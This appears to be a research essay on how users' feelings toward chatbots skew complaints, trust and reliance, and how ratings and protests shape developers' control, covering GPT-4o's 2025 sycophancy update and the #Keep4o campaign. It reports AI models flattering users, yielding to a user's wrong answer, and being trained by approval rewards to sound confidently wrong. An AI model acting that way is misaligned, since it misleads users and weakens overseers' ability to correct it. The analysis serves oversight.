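If users report some chatbots' errors more readily than others', complaint counts are a poor way to compare the chatbots. Suppose a company runs two models, one warm and one curt, and each makes 100 errors in the same number of conversations. (All numbers here are invented.) Users notice 50 of each model's errors. They report only 10 of the warm model's errors because they like it, but 30 of the curt model's because it irritates them.

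| | Warm model | Curt model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 100 |
| Errors users notice | 50 | 50 |
| Share of noticed errors that users report | 20% | 60% |
| Errors reported | 10 | 30 |

A company that judged the models by complaints would think the curt model made three times as many errors, and might replace it with the warm one. The warm model could be much worse without the company realising. If it made 200 errors, users would report 20, fewer than the 30 they reported for the curt model. It would have to make 300 errors before the two counts were equal.

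Nobody has measured these reporting rates for real chatbots, and the bias could go the other way. If the curt model's users gave up on it without complaining, the company would hear less about its errors than about the warm model's. The company couldn't tell from complaint counts alone which was happening. Ratings have the same weakness, and this matters more when developers also use them to train the model.

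### Other ways to find the errors

**Asking through a neutral channel.** The studies by Nass and colleagues suggest a simple remedy: have something other than the chatbot ask for feedback. In the example, a perfect survey would reveal all 50 errors that users noticed in each model, and the warm model would lose its advantage. Heyselaar found that it made no difference which computer asked, so a company shouldn't expect much from a separate form alone. But a form costs little, and the company can also change the question to "Did any answer turn out to be wrong?" instead of "How was your experience?", which invites users to say whether they liked the chatbot. Asking a week or two later would also give people like the shoe buyer time to find out whether an answer was wrong.

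A survey also has gaps, because many people won't answer and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. Some will have forgotten what the chatbot told them. Aharoni and Fridlund's result is also a reason to keep the form plain, because people may be more eager to please an interviewer that seems human.

**Sampling conversations.** A company can also review a random sample of conversations without waiting for complaints. Only this method can find errors that users never noticed, and users' feelings don't affect which conversations are chosen. If reviewers read a tenth of the conversations in the example and caught every error, they would expect to find about ten errors from each model. But they could easily find six from one and fourteen from the other by chance, so a company would need a larger sample to compare two similar models.

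The reviewers also have to recognise errors. The thirty-day answer looks fine to anyone who doesn't check the shop's returns page, which takes time. Privacy is another obstacle, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a stranger to read. Having an AI model read the conversations instead, as Shao and colleagues did, protects users but makes the results hard to check.

**Inferring dissatisfaction from behaviour.** Software can check every conversation with little effort for signs of trouble, such as repeated questions, sudden changes in tone or users who stop coming back. This can identify annoyed users who never press a feedback button. At the accuracy Saito and colleagues achieved, though, most flags would be false alarms, so the method would be more useful for choosing conversations to review than for counting errors.

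Signs of dissatisfaction may also vary between groups of users. In the English conversations, some methods did much better when they could compare a message with the same user's previous one. The comparison didn't help much in the Polish, Spanish or Japanese conversations, although those samples were small. The software might also repeat the bias in the complaints. If people stay polite when a warm model makes a mistake, their messages will contain fewer of these signs, and the warm model will again look better than it is.

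A more basic problem is that dissatisfied users aren't always right. Ammari and colleagues describe a student who kept insisting on a wrong answer to a statistics question. ChatGPT changed its answer three times under this pressure and ended on the student's wrong choice. Software that looked for dissatisfaction might have flagged the correct answers the student disputed and missed the final error because the student was happy with it.

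The methods work better together. Complaints can provide leads, since an angry user may describe an error that no reviewer would have thought to look for. Random samples are better for estimating how common errors are and how many go unreported. Suppose reviewers confirmed 50 errors by each model in these samples and found that users had reported five of the warm model's and fifteen of the curt model's. The company could then estimate the reporting rates at 10% and 30%. Dividing the original 10 and 30 complaints by those rates gives an estimate of 100 errors for each model.

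## How users' feelings change how much they rely on a chatbot

An unreported error does less harm if the user who noticed it becomes more careful. But a chatbot that has made one mistake may still be right most of the time, and a user who stops listening to it altogether loses its good advice too. A rough estimate of how much one error should lower a user's trust helps show whether angry users overreact to an error or grateful users react too little.

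### How much trust one error should cost

Suppose the shoe buyer had already asked the chatbot nine factual questions, checked every answer, and found all nine right. Suppose also that the buyer started with no idea how reliable the chatbot was, so that every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. (Statisticians call this a uniform prior.) The chance that the next answer is right is then:

estimated reliability = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

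After nine right answers out of nine, this gives an estimate of 10/11, or about 0.91. The tenth answer, the thirty-day limit, is wrong, so the estimate falls to 10/12, or about 0.83. One error should lower the buyer's trust by about eight percentage points. Deciding that the chatbot is now no better than a coin toss would be an overreaction, but the buyer should trust it somewhat less than before.

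Trust should also come back slowly. The chatbot would need ten more correct answers in a row to return to 0.91, so a user who is still wary after five isn't necessarily resentful.

The rule is only a rough standard. One error matters less when the record is longer. After 98 correct answers in a row, an error lowers the estimate only from 0.99 to 0.98. The rule also treats all questions alike, although a mistake about one shop's returns policy is better evidence about the chatbot's accuracy on other shops' policies than on the capital of Peru. And users can count only the errors they find. If three of the nine earlier answers were wrong and the buyer hadn't noticed, the estimate after the tenth answer should be 7/12, or 0.58. A buyer who angrily lowered their estimate to 0.50 would then be closer to the correct figure than one who calmly calculated 0.83.

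How much a buyer should rely on the chatbot also depends on the alternatives. If the buyer's own guesses about returns policies are right 60% of the time, a chatbot that is right 83% of the time is still worth consulting, though the shop's website is more reliable than either.

### Losing trust after a mistake

The best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's mistakes is older than today's chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants whether they wanted their pay to depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. Since they had good evidence that the person's forecasts were worse, their choice is hard to defend as caution.

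In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, the people who favoured an algorithm's advice hadn't seen it fail. The two results are compatible if people expect a lot from algorithms at first and then give up on them too quickly after seeing them fail. Neither result shows that people give up out of resentment. A forecasting model doesn't apologize or sound sure of itself, and people might abandon it out of disappointment.

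Researchers have studied anger more directly in customer service. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) combined an analysis of a telecommunications company's chatbot data with four experiments. The data contained more than 1.5 million customer text entries, according to Rhonda Hadi, one of the researchers, in *Humanizing Chatbots* (2019). Customers were generally more satisfied when the chatbot seemed more human, but those who arrived angry were much less satisfied. Human-like chatbots also lowered angry customers' opinion of the company and their intention to buy from it again.

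One reason may be that a name and a face lead people to expect more of a chatbot. Angry customers are especially bothered when it falls short because they badly want a good outcome, and anger inclines people to blame and punish someone. This fits Joo's finding that human details increase blame, and it suggests that a company shouldn't give its complaints chatbot a cheerful name and a cartoon face.

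Crolic and colleagues measured customers' satisfaction, opinions and intentions, not whether they followed the chatbot's advice, so the study provides limited evidence about reliance. Many of the customers were also presumably angry about something other than the chatbot, such as a bill. To show under-reliance, an experiment would have to give angry users correct advice and see whether they rejected it.

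### How trust recovers

Users' annoyance at a failure may not last long. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, had 257 people carry out tasks with a prototype chatbot for banking and insurance. Depending on the participant, the conversation broke down on the first, second or third task, or not at all. After a breakdown, participants' feelings and their trust in the chatbot for the task at hand recovered once the chatbot completed a later task. Their overall trust was lower the more recent the breakdown was.

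By the rule above, two successes and one failure give an estimate of 3/5, or 0.60, whether the failure came first or last. People who had just seen a failure may have given it too much weight, or people who had seen one earlier may have forgiven it too easily. A recent failure would deserve more weight if the chatbot's reliability were changing, as it can when a company updates it, but participants had little reason to think it was changing during a short experiment.

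Surprisingly, Følstad and colleagues found that the importance of a task had no effect on how participants felt about the chatbot afterwards. They had chosen the tasks by asking 63 other people to assess 60 candidates. However, the tasks were still scenarios, and participants weren't risking their own money.

Regaining trust quickly could be a problem for the shoe buyer. If the chatbot next gives good advice about cleaning suede, the buyer may feel better about it and trust it again on returns policies, even though it is no more reliable on them. The buyer might also be angrier than these participants were, because they discovered the error only after it had cost them money.

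Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with a factual error in the third. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model. Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings.

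This is partly what the rule would predict. Two right answers give an estimate of 0.75, and an error on the third question lowers it to 0.60. That drop is about twice the shoe buyer's because the model had a shorter record. Three more right answers would bring the estimate back to 0.75, and with no further errors it would reach 0.91 by the twentieth question. The rule also predicts that trust will rise quickly and then more slowly, as participants' trust did. Trust in a model should recover more slowly than ratings of its individual answers, because an earlier mistake is a reason to doubt the model even when the latest answer looks right.

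But some participants said they still distrusted the model after it became accurate. If they meant that they still thought it unreliable after 17 right answers in a row, they were overreacting. The researchers also tried three ways to restore trust: showing confidence scores, explaining what the system could do, and giving users some feedback and control. None worked better than the others.

### When the chatbot corrects itself

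How a user who likes a chatbot reacts to its mistakes may depend on who points them out. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and told them its favourite cuisine was Italian. Drew then made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage.

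| Who corrected the error | Trust in Drew (1–7) | Drew's perceived expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false claim (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The corrections worked about equally well: the differences in the last column were not significant. But participants thought better of Drew when Drew had made the correction. Some took it as a sign of honesty, and one said it showed that "he learns and updates his sources". In the other groups, some people reacted against Drew's friendliness. One suspected Drew of being "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie", which sounds much like resentment.

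Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility. However, participants rated Drew only at the end, and Drew made the same mistake in every group. The experiment therefore shows that trust was higher after self-correction than after outside correction, but not whether it was as high as before the error, or as high as it should have been. A chatbot that catches its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't, but the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew hadn't shown that it could catch its own errors.

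The paper also examined whether a social connection made corrections more persuasive. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who said they had disclosed more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). In the other two groups the correlation was close to zero. The paper reports that four measures of the relationship explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change in the Drew group, which is hard to believe given such a modest correlation. The published statistics look like those of a model without the usual constant term, which can greatly inflate the percentage. The analysis covered only 102 people, about a third in each group, so even the correlation is uncertain.

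If the connection does make people more receptive, it probably does so for false statements as well as true ones. One participant in the webpage group said that Drew had seemed credible, but "that was probably because he was so pleasant". Small talk might make people more likely to accept what comes next, whether it is a correction or a mistake.

### Flattery and trust

People may also feel warmly toward a chatbot because it takes their side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is accurate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the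 third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

People who received approval from the AI rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted it 6 to 9% more. They were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. In the live conversations, approval left people 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

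The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to an intention to return, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone did. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from resentment of the critical AI rather than gratitude to the flattering one.

The rule for estimating reliability suggests how flattery could lead to over-reliance. A user can check a returns policy, but nobody announces the right answer to a quarrel with a sister. The user may then count every agreeable reply as a right one. If a chatbot gives nine pieces of advice and three are bad but flattering, someone who counts all nine as good will estimate its reliability at 0.91, when the estimate should be 7/11, or 0.64. Participants did often describe the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", which fits this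 explanation. (Users' approval can also lead developers to make a model more flattering, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.)

### Whether people believe warmer models more readily

Warmth is different from flattery, because a chatbot can tell someone kindly that they are wrong. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from flattery and found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right participants thought they had been.

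However, making a model warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to write in a warmer style and then tested them on questions with known answers. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the question included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France. They also trained three of the models in a similar way to write in a cold style, which did not consistently reduce accuracy.

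The accuracy gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when it expressed admiration for the model. Anger made no significant difference, so an angry message may not make a warm model any less accurate. However, the messages were written for the experiment, and the models date from 2024.

Users seem to trust warm chatbots slightly more, which matters if those chatbots are wrong more often. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people talked to chatbots with different personalities. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. Trust rose by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale from the least to the most competent version, and by 0.6 from the coldest to the warmest. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more human, but competence did not. Participants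 could evidently tell a friendly chatbot from a capable one, but the researchers had deliberately made the difference in competence large. Warmth may affect trust more when an ordinary user compares two fluent chatbots, because differences in competence are harder to see.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. For half the participants the chatbot was neutral, and for the rest it used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!". Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

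When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high if it was warm. But participants with the warm chatbot did not get significantly more of these questions wrong. Both can be true because each question had three wrong options, so some people who followed the warm chatbot might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. Warmth also raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, although that result just missed statistical significance. The simplest reading is that people agreed with the warm chatbot somewhat more often, whether or not it was right.

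That could still be harmful if the warm chatbot is also less accurate. Yazan and colleagues kept the two chatbots equally accurate, and the models trained by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had no human users. None of these researchers measured how many of the extra errors people accept when warmth training makes a model less accurate.

### When users rely too little

Users can also rely on AI too little, which discussions of gratitude and flattery can obscure. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found more under-reliance than over-reliance in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, each team gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then settled on a final answer. Teams that were wrong at first failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time, while teams that were right at first switched to a wrong AI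 answer 1.7% of the time.

Both figures are low, and the comparison depends on what the AI teammates suggested.

| Situation | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| One or both AIs backed the team's first answer | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| Neither AI backed the team's first answer | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

Most teams that started with the right answer had at least one AI that agreed with them, so they had little reason to change it. When both AIs disagreed with the team, over-reliance was much more common than under-reliance, although 12.9% of 62 is only eight cases. About half of the under-reliance came from the 31 cases in which one AI agreed with the team's mistake, so those teams were also relying on an AI, but one that was wrong.

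So the tournament shows that either under-reliance or over-reliance can be more common, depending on the situation, not that under-reliance is generally the bigger problem. Gor and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found under-reliance more common across human-AI systems. They contrast field research in which judges ignored helpful bail recommendations with research in which doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions. A company that tries to reduce over-reliance by making users generally more suspicious could therefore make some of the users' decisions worse.

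In another part of the tournament's game, AI teammates could answer on their own, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. One AI heard the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the embarrassed team immediately asked to mute the AI.

Teams muted their AI teammates later than the best possible moment in 73% of cases, which suggests that they were more often too patient than too hasty. If anger at such mistakes made people overreact, we would expect early muting, but only 18% of mutings came early, by almost ten questions on average. This is a harsh standard, since only someone who knew every question in advance could have identified the best moment. Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Teams could still see the muted AI's suggestions in the other part of the game, so they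 could stop relying on its timing and still use its knowledge, which is a much more precise response than giving up on it altogether.

### How few studies connect feelings to reliance

Nobody can say whether the teams that muted an AI were angry or just practical, because the tournament didn't measure feelings. Most of the other studies measured feelings but not behaviour.

| Study | Feelings or attitudes measured | Behaviour or judgment measured |
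|---|---|---|
| Crolic and colleagues | Anger, satisfaction, opinion of the company | None that shows reliance |
| Følstad and colleagues | Emotion, trust | None that shows reliance |
| Martell and colleagues | Trust, perceived reliability | None that shows reliance |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Trust, closeness, frustration | None that shows reliance |
| Sen and Lee | Trust, liking, self-disclosure | Change in belief after a true correction |
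| Cheng and colleagues | Trust, intention to return | Judgments about a dispute, letters to the other person |
| Yazan and colleagues | Trust in chatbots | Agreement with right and wrong answers, sites visited |
| Gor and colleagues | None | Switching answers, muting |

How much people trust a chatbot may be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, some participants believed that the reply came from an AI and others believed that a person had written it. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted the source less and thought its replies were worse, yet its approval swayed their judgment of the dispute just as much. Users who say they have lost faith in a chatbot may likewise still be influenced by it.

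Of the eight studies, only the one by Yazan and colleagues connects a measured attitude to a clear reliance error. People who expressed more trust in chatbots were more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong, and less likely to visit websites where they might have found the right ones. Trust therefore helped or hurt depending on whether the chatbot was right, and it had no significant effect on accuracy across all the questions.

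Even this link is only a correlation. The researchers asked about trust after the questions, so people who had caught the chatbot making mistakes may have lowered their ratings as a result. Trusting chatbots to find information is also different from feeling grateful to them, and a cautious user can distrust every chatbot without resenting any of them.

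## How user approval and protest affect what developers can change

Developers oversee a chatbot by training it, changing its behaviour and sometimes withdrawing it. One user's thanks or anger has little effect on this work, but the reactions of millions of users can influence it. These reactions reach a company mainly through ratings, which can change what a model learns, and public protest, which can make a model harder to change or remove.

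### Ratings as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Companies usually combine several rewards, for instance for being correct, being safe and pleasing users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that predicts how likely an answer is to get a "Love" reaction from a user. It reports that these predictions closely tracked the real rate of Love reactions across ten updates (a correlation of 0.95), but warns that a reward based on them alone would mostly capture positive tone.

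The weight of each reward matters a great deal. Suppose a model could give the shoe buyer either of two answers. It could say "You have thirty days, so there's no rush!", or it could say that it couldn't find the policy and link to the shop's website. The buyer likes the first answer better and rates it before the shop refuses the refund. The accuracy scorer suspects that the first answer is wrong but isn't sure, because it doesn't know every shop's policy. If w is the weight on approval, then:

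total reward = (1 − w) × accuracy score + w × approval score

The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Accuracy score | Approval score | Total reward if w = 0.2 | Total reward if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You have thirty days" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| "I couldn't find the policy" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The wrong answer gets the higher reward when w is above 0.375. The accuracy scorer is as good as before but counts for less. A model trained this way would learn to sound sure about returns policies, and users would thank it for that.

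### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

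The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI came to believe that this and other changes, including how the model used memory and more recent data, had together weakened its main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account describes no test of the update with and without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

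Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it based its decision on the users' reaction. It later said this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching how people used the model and what they said about it, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Users' feedback had helped both cause and expose the problem, possibly because people like being flattered but find a pattern of flattery easier to notice when they compare their conversations.

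OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help with errors that users discover later, like the thirty-day limit, but not with those they never discover.

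### Whether users usually reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people generally prefer a model that agrees with them, as the April episode might suggest. It used three datasets of people's choices between answers. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The measure was the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

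| Collection | Who chose | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and some of it was reasonable, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. But Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured agreement when someone's moral claim was wrong, while the annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how researchers ask matters as well as whom they ask. Of the three, Chatbot Arena is probably the most like a thumbs-up button, since its voters were ordinary users picking the answer they liked. Its result is therefore a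 reason to be careful with ratings from a live product.

However, most sycophancy may begin before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had learned most of their sycophancy from earlier training, including from example answers that developers had chosen.

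The study used small models and didn't test what happens when a company adds live ratings to a finished product, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's account. But it does matter for blame. Yang and colleagues point out that explaining sycophancy by what users prefer draws attention away from developers' decisions. In the April case, too, OpenAI decided how much users' ratings would count.

Ratings are least useful when users don't realise that a conversation has harmed them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that strangers were persecuting the user. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when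 users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and these users often said they regretted what they had done.

The comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The bias also doesn't have to reach the model. The researchers tested a system that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. It neither favoured nor discouraged harmful answers of this kind much on 360 prompts designed to invite them. That is better than copying users' approval, but it doesn't correct the problem.

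### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users can also influence a developer by protesting. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. The next day, after users protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for people on the paid Plus plan. By 12 August, all paying users had it back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

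Some users had lost a tool they worked with, and others felt they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman acknowledged that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and said that suddenly removing models people depended on for work had been a mistake.

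On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users fifteen days, which may not count as "plenty of notice". The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but it had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so the share among those customers was presumably higher. Other companies' software could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, although Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access is due to end in January 2027.

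The protest may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth. Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, so a company that responds to protest this way needs to check for new errors as well as whether users are happier.

### What the protesters wanted

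*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed relational attachment, for example by calling the model a friend. About 13% expressed practical dependency, such as having built a creative business around it, and 6% expressed both. The 27% may be too low, because a separate category for posts that treated the model as more than a tool covered 33% of posts.

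Lai concludes that being denied a choice turned users' private grievances into a collective protest about rights. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights, consent or having a say (27.7%, compared with 14.9% of other posts), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of the difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced", and about half of those posts also used the language of rights. In 41 posts that described the loss of choice more mildly, the rate was no higher than usual. Ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, so a few people could have produced much of the pattern. Everyone in the sample was already posting under the hashtag, so the study can compare kinds of posts but can't show what led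 people to protest.

Later posts suggest that advance notice doesn't prevent a protest. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance, rather than around the sudden removal in August. This is still compatible with Lai's explanation, because the warning gave users no more choice than before.

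Wu also used an AI model to sort the posts by what they demanded. Of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. A post could make more than one demand. About 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved, including safety measures, and 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. These figures are provisional because Wu has not yet checked the demand categories against human judgment.

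The balance between attachment and other complaints may also vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours after the change. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the difference to a greater emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture, but didn't measure that emphasis. The coding rules may also have widened the gap, because they put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and emotionally ambiguous posts were more common in Japanese.

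None of these studies can show how ChatGPT's users as a whole felt. The service had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, while the posts in Lai's sample came from 381 accounts and those in Wu's from 6,270. People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to post about GPT-4o. Those who did post were writing for an audience and may have exaggerated their grief or anger.

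### Whether protest obstructs oversight or provides it

**The case that attachment obstructs oversight.** Shortly before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, yet the company brought it back within days. Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a developer can easily change a model, because users experience even a safety measure as the loss of a companion. The high ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs suggest that the users most affected by a fault may also be the least able to see it.

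A dispute in September 2025 fits this argument better than the August removal does. As a safety measure, OpenAI had begun switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Wu lists opposition to such switching among the protesters' demands. Some protesters also wanted OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, describes one such proposal from October 2026. If OpenAI agreed, anyone could keep running GPT-4o, and the company could never correct or withdraw those copies.

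The August protest is limited evidence that users' attachment can obstruct developers. OpenAI had not presented the removal as a safety recall, and according to Willison, one aim of GPT-5 was to spare people from choosing between models. Attachment may have delayed GPT-4o's retirement, but OpenAI went ahead with it six months later despite an even larger wave of posts. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have given way in August if it had removed the model for safety reasons.

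The protest was arguably a form of oversight, since many of the protesters were trying to hold OpenAI to account. In Lai's sample, about half of the replies were addressed to Altman or OpenAI. Users also knew things the company apparently didn't, such as how much work depended on GPT-4o. Large customers can protect themselves with contracts, but an individual can usually only leave or complain, and leaving is little use to someone who wants a model that no other company offers. The complaints led OpenAI to admit a mistake and restore what it had taken away.

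Not every protest depends on attachment, either. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported in November 2026 that fans of the model considered its replacement inferior. A petition from the same month, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), objects to the planned removal of a voice feature mainly because people rely on it for work, education and accessibility. These are ordinary complaints about a product, and a company should want to hear them.

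Both readings can be true of the same protest, and even of the same user. Someone who loves GPT-4o may be right that OpenAI should have given more notice but wrong that the model is good for them, so it makes more sense to judge the demands than the feelings behind them. A company that explains a change, gives users time to adapt and lets them save their work can still fix or withdraw a faulty model. If it promises permanent access or releases the weights, it gives up some or all of that control.

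Platformer recommends that companies give at least several months' notice before removing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. GPT-4o falls between the ordinary case and the exception, because its faults could seriously hurt some users without threatening everyone. In such cases, a company could give shorter notice and publish its evidence of harm, so that users could challenge the decision but not automatically block it.

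## What a chatbot's apology does to trust and reliance

A chatbot usually apologizes within seconds of a complaint, while the company may take months to correct or withdraw a faulty model. Many users will get no response other than the apology. Researchers study such apologies as a form of trust repair, meaning anything a system says or does after an error to restore the user's trust. Most of their experiments compare how well different wordings restore trust. For oversight, it matters more whether users then rely on the chatbot when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

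### The parts of an apology

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems and lists twelve components of an apology. Some concern manner, such as paying attention to how the other person reacts. Five others are especially useful for comparing what chatbots write, and the table applies them to the shoe buyer's case.

| Part | What the chatbot might write | What the buyer could learn from it |
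|---|---|---|
| Regret | "I'm so sorry about your refund." | Almost nothing about the next answer |
| Responsibility | "That was my mistake." | That the shop and the buyer were not at fault |
| Explanation | "I gave a typical limit without opening the shop's returns page." | When similar errors are likely |
| Promise | "I'll check the shop's page in future." | What to expect next time |
| Repair | "Here is the page, which gives a limit of fourteen days." | The right answer, and where to confirm it |

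What the buyer learns depends on whether the words are true, and the buyer can easily check only the last row. (Whether a chatbot can really apologize, in the sense that people do, is a separate question.)

According to Harland and colleagues, an apology can comfort the victim, restore the offender's standing, and give the victim information. That information can show where things went wrong and help the victim judge how far to trust the offender afterwards. But "I'm so sorry" may comfort the shoe buyer without helping them decide whether to believe the tip about writing to the complaints address.

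### What each part does to trust

Apologies seem to restore only a little trust. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies of trust repair by robots, with 3,763 participants in total. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that the overall effect was statistically significant but small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

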